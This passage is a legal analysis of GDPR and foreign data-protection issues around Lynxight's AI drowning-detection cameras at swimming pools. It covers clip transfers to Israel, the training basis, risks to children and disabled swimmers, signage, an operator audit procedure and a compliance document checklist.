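| Storing the clips | Lynxight Ltd., with Amazon's Luxembourg company as host | Same as for training | Depends on where the servers and support staff are |

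A pool that gives clips to Lynxight Ltd. is probably making a transfer even if the files sit on a server in Europe. Under the European Data Protection Board's conditions, the recipient's location matters, and Lynxight Ltd. is in the Israeli town of Yokne'am Illit. The policy mentions access from Israel only for "some of the footage", but giving the company the rest would probably be a transfer too.

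This makes little difference at present, because the European Commission's adequacy decision for Israel covers the transfer. The operator still has to ask where the servers are and whether anyone in a third country can open the clips, since Amazon's Luxembourg address doesn't show either.

### Whether legitimate interests can support the training

The adequacy decision doesn't make the training itself lawful. For that, Lynxight relies on two legitimate interests: its own commercial interest and the safety of swimmers at every pool that uses the system. Both interests are real, and swimmer safety carries significant weight.

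Necessity is harder to show. Lynxight argues that the software has to learn what a drowning looks like from real footage. This is plausible for real emergencies, which are rare and hard to act out, but less convincing for false alarms. An employee could re-enact the short dives that set off most of the alerts in Karlsruhe, although Lynxight would reply that staged dives lack the glare and crowds of a busy afternoon.

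According to the company's own description in the policy, the system needs only to tell one person's outline from another's and follow their movements, and doesn't use faces. This also weakens the case for keeping people recognisable in the clips, so Lynxight or the pool could blur faces or lower the resolution before the clips leave the building.

Then the company has to weigh its interests against the swimmers'. The clips are short and silent, few of them are used for training, and the people in them benefit from a better system. But swimmers are nearly undressed and don't expect a stranger in another country to watch them. Children's interests count for more under the GDPR, and a clip of an eight-year-old could still be in storage when the child is thirteen. Children are probably in many of the clips, since the Cologne pool also runs the system during school sessions.

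Some swimmers are also more likely to trigger alerts than others. Bäderland acknowledges that people with limited mobility can set off its system by staying still for a long time, even when they are in no danger. If Lynxight reacts in the same way, disabled swimmers will appear in more clips than other swimmers, and a clip may reveal their disability.

Swimmers have a right to object, but they can hardly use it, because they don't know that they caused an alert or that a clip exists. The operator can protect them better by refusing in its contract to supply clips for training.

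Legitimate interests could probably support training on blurred clips, and on footage of real emergencies that Lynxight keeps under tight control, but they are a weak basis for storing clips of recognisable children for five years when the software doesn't need their faces.

A city that runs its own pool has less freedom to share footage. The new state act lets public bodies use personal data to train AI for their own tasks if they can't achieve the AI's purpose effectively in another way. That doesn't obviously cover handing footage to a company that sells its product to other pools. Another provision lets a public body pass data to a private company that credibly shows a legitimate interest, but not if the people concerned have an interest worth protecting in stopping the transfer, as swimmers plainly do.

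### What to tell swimmers

Under the operator's name, the sign at the entrance could read:

*Cameras over the water help our lifeguards to spot swimmers in difficulty. Short clips of alerts go to the manufacturer, Lynxight in Israel, which also uses them to improve the system. The EU recognises Israel as protecting personal data adequately. Scan the code for details and to object.*

The full notice adds the legal basis for each stage, the storage periods, the recipients, contact details for the data-protection officer, and swimmers' rights, including the right to complain to the regulator. Lynxight has its own duty to inform swimmers, but hardly any of them will look for a policy on its website, so the pool should link to that policy.

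Hamburg's notice is a good model for explaining the technology. It tells swimmers how many cameras there are, that the software tracks joints and limbs, and that the pool consulted the regulator first. The University of Southampton's *Poolview Plus+ drowning detection system*, a page about a different product, is better on the law. It names the university as controller and legitimate interests as the legal basis, and explains who may open a recording. But it mentions "secure remote access controls" without explaining who logs in, or from where, and a pool that copied the page should add those details.

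### Comparing what three operators say about storage

Three operators of the same system give different accounts of what they keep.

| Operator | What it tells the public | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Europabad, Karlsruhe | The system stores no images, "only movement patterns" | Whether this includes clips that go to Lynxight |
| KölnBäder, Cologne | Video stays on site and is gone after 60 seconds, and the operator can't open it | Whether the system copies an alert clip first, and who can open it |
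| Imperial College London | Footage lasts seven days unless an incident review needs it, and staff must make a formal request to see it | Who grants the request, and whether the vendor has copies |

None of these accounts mentions a clip that the vendor may keep for five years. They could all still be true, because the sites may have different equipment and contracts, and Lynxight may not take clips from all of them.

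The accounts may also describe different kinds of data. Lynxight's *How Long Should AI Pool Camera Footage Be Retained?* distinguishes continuous video, short event clips, alert records and head counts. Karlsruhe's "movement patterns" could be the alert records, while the retention periods in Cologne and London could apply to the continuous video. KölnBäder says that the system stores video only locally, which is the hardest account to reconcile with the policy. If that includes alert clips, the pool has either switched off the export or never had it.

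In its article, Lynxight advises operators to delete routine footage within days and says that keeping it longer doesn't make swimmers safer. The article doesn't discuss training, and the company's policy says that keeping training footage for a shorter period would make detection worse. An operator that follows the article could therefore delete its own video after a week while Lynxight keeps some of the clips for years.

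Imperial College London's page *Lynxight safety system* also tells swimmers that the system collects no personal data. Lynxight's own article contradicts this, treating the continuous video as personal data because swimmers are identifiable in it. The page also lists "pool user demographics" among the things the software classifies. An EU pool should ask whether that function is on, because if it is, the pool may have to tell swimmers that AI is sorting them by bodily features.

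An operator can check its own system in an afternoon, while the pool is closed:

1. Read the contract and the settings to see whether the system sends clips to the vendor, and who can switch this off.
2. Ask an employee who has agreed to be filmed to float motionless until the system raises an alert, and note the time.
3. Wait longer than the stated storage period, then try to replay the event from the lifeguards' feedback screen and the recorder.
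4. Log the outgoing traffic throughout, and look for an upload after the alert.
5. Have the employee ask Lynxight for a copy of the clip, giving the pool, the date and the time.

If Lynxight sends the clip, the operator knows that its public statement is incomplete. If Lynxight says it has nothing, that answer is weaker evidence, because the company may have deleted the clip or be unable to tell who is in it.

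### Changing one fact at a time

If the vendor were in India, which has no adequacy decision, the legal basis for the cameras would stay the same, but the operator would need a transfer impact assessment and standard contractual clauses. It would use the controller-to-controller version for training and the controller-to-processor version for technical support.

If Indian law failed the assessment, encryption wouldn't help, because the vendor's staff have to watch the clips. The operator would then have to show that the authorities don't apply the law to footage like this, or keep the clips on site. Swimmers' consent couldn't replace these steps, because the clips are sent abroad regularly. The operator would also have to remove the sentence about adequacy from the sign.

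**Face recognition at the turnstile.** If the Europabad let season-ticket holders enter by face scan, it would need their explicit consent and an equal entrance for everyone else. Even then, the scan might fail the necessity test because, according to the German guidance on pools, barriers or sufficiently high turnstiles can normally keep people out of areas they haven't paid for. A city-run pool also couldn't use the new state provision on AI cameras, because checking tickets doesn't protect anyone's life.

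Israel's adequacy decision would cover the templates as well as the clips, so the transfer route wouldn't change. But the gate would make the clips more sensitive, because its list of names and arrival times would make it easier to identify the swimmers. The operator should therefore keep the gate and camera systems separate.

If the same pool were in Seoul, its cameras would need a sign but no consent. The Korean regulator hasn't recognised Israel as a destination, so for the live service the pool could use the outsourcing route and give the required details in its privacy policy. That route fits ticket holders better than a parent watching from the side.

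After the Kakao Pay decision, training on the clips probably wouldn't count as outsourcing, because Lynxight does it for its own benefit. The pool would normally need consent to hand over the clips and, unless Lynxight held an accepted certification, separate consent to export them. It can't collect either consent from everyone in the water, so the practical answer is to run the system on site and send no clips for training.

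If the same pool were in Shanghai, Chinese law would require its cameras to serve public security, and preventing drownings plausibly counts. Using the images to train a company's product doesn't, so that would need each swimmer's separate consent.

Sending clips to Israel would generally require separate consent too, and the legal mechanism for the transfer would depend on who appears in them. Data about children under 14 is sensitive, so the pool would need a standard contract or a certification if even one child that young were recognisable. A pool that hosts school classes should therefore keep its clips in China and find a vendor that can maintain the system from within the country.

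### The documents to have on file

For the Karlsruhe version, an inspector should be able to follow the operator's decisions through the documents below. For the vendor's part of the file, Lynxight's *GDPR Questions to Ask Any Pool Camera Analytics Vendor* sensibly advises requesting the answers in writing before installing the system and treating them as evidence rather than reassurance.

| Document | What it has to show |
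|---|---|
| Map of the images | Where continuous video, alert clips, alert records and counts are stored, and every country from which someone can open them |
| Test record | Results of the disconnection test, the staged alert and the traffic log, with dates |
| Legal-basis assessment for the cameras | Dangers at this pool, the alternatives considered, and why swimmers' interests don't override the purpose |
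| Data-protection impact assessment | Risks to children and disabled swimmers, and what the operator did about them |
| Decision on training clips | Either a contract term and a setting that stop them, or a separate assessment covering blurring and storage time |
| Contract with the vendor | Its role at each stage, its subcontractors, the server location and a ban on adding countries without agreement |
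| Transfer record | The adequacy decision for Israel, the date of the last check, and signed clauses that take over if it ends |
| Sign and full notice | A photograph of the sign in place, and a notice that matches the test results |
| Deletion and access logs | That clips disappear on time, and who opened any that didn't |
| Procedure for requests | How staff handle an objection or a request for a copy, including from a parent |
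| Lifeguard instructions | That supervision continues as before and doesn't depend on an alert |
| Review date | When the operator will look again at the false alarms, the law and the need for the cameras |
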